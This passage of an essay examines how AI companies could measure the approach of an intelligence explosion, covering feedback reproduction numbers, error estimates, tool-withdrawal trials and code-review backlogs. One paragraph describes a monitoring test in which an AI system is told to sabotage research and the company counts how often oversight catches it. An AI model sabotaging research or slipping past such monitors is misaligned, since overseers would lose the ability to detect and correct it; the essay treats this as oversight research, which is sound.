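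Another test comes from *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulated communities of language-model agents that share resources and measured the correlation between successive states. The correlation fell to 0.958 when the agents lacked one of the values under study. The paper interprets this as a sign of faster recovery and a greater distance from a tipping point. At 0.958, a disturbance halves in about 16 steps. However, the paper compares different communities and does not follow one towards a collapse. Successive states are also highly correlated in a population that steadily grows or shrinks, even if no tipping point is near.

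### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues propose two kinds of evidence for detecting the start of an intelligence explosion. One is how much of the research AI does, such as its share of research contributions. The other is the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency. They say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. They also concede that an intelligence explosion still needs to be defined precisely enough to be detected.

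*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) sets out 14 measures in more detail. Several would be fairly easy to collect, including the share of research spending that goes to computing power, the number of researchers, and how a company divides its chips between tasks. A shift in spending from people to chips could be a sign of automation, but it could also result from chips becoming more expensive. Gains in efficiency show the pace of progress but not its cause.

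Trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together would give better evidence of what AI adds. Their results would be hard to compare over time, though, because the people in next year's trial will have different skills. The test tasks also tend to be tidier than real research, so a company could pass the point where AI does better alone than with people on those tasks while people were still essential for choosing what to work on.

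Some of the 14 measures concern oversight, and the theory of slowing down may fit oversight better than capability. A company that reviews AI-written code has something like a stable state, in which the queue of unreviewed work is short and becomes short again after a busy week. Suppose its reviewers can check 100 changes a day and a busy period leaves 100 extra changes waiting. If 80 new changes normally arrive each day, the backlog clears in 5 days. At 95 a day it takes 20 days, and at 99 it takes 100. Such backlogs are frequent and usually clear in days or weeks, so a company could notice within months that recovery was slowing.

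Reviewers can keep the queue short by checking less carefully, which hides the problem. To catch this, a company could plant faults and record how many the reviewers find and how quickly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which an AI system follows instructions to sabotage research and the company counts how often its monitoring notices. They point out that this doesn't show whether a system would attempt sabotage without being told to. Slower recovery would show that oversight was running out of capacity, but the company could probably restore that capacity by hiring reviewers or slowing the work. Evidence of a second stable state would require something more, such as a backlog that made reviewers worse at their job.

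For capability, the most informative figure is the strength of the feedback per development cycle, or reproduction number. Burtsev lists what a company would need to measure: how much better AI raises research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next system, how much harder research has become, how long the cycle takes, and how much passes between companies. Successive estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 would give a real warning before the number reached 1.

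The estimates would be rough, though. Within one company, the reproduction number is the product of the first two quantities divided by the third. If each has an independent error of 20%, the result has an error of about 35%, so with an estimate of 0.75, the true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The trend would be more reliable than any single value if the same errors recurred each time. But six-month cycles yield only two estimates a year, and a new training method could raise the number abruptly between estimates.

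Small experiments could reduce the error in the first of these quantities. A company could withdraw AI tools from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare their output with that of the other teams. If a typical team's output differs from the average by about half, around 16 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect a halving of output. Detecting a difference of a fifth would take about 100 teams in each group, so the company could miss a small change from one generation of models to the next.

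People used to AI may work badly for the first few weeks without it, which would exaggerate its benefit in the trial. Teams without the tools would still use code and ideas from teams that had them, which would hide some of the benefit. The trial also would not show how much of the extra output contributes to a more capable successor.

A longer withdrawal could test how well teams can do the work without AI, which the growth figures can't show. If teams never got back to the level they had reached before they first used AI, that would be evidence of lost skill. If they recovered within a few months, but more slowly each year, the company would have measured a recovery rate in the original sense for their ability to work unaided.
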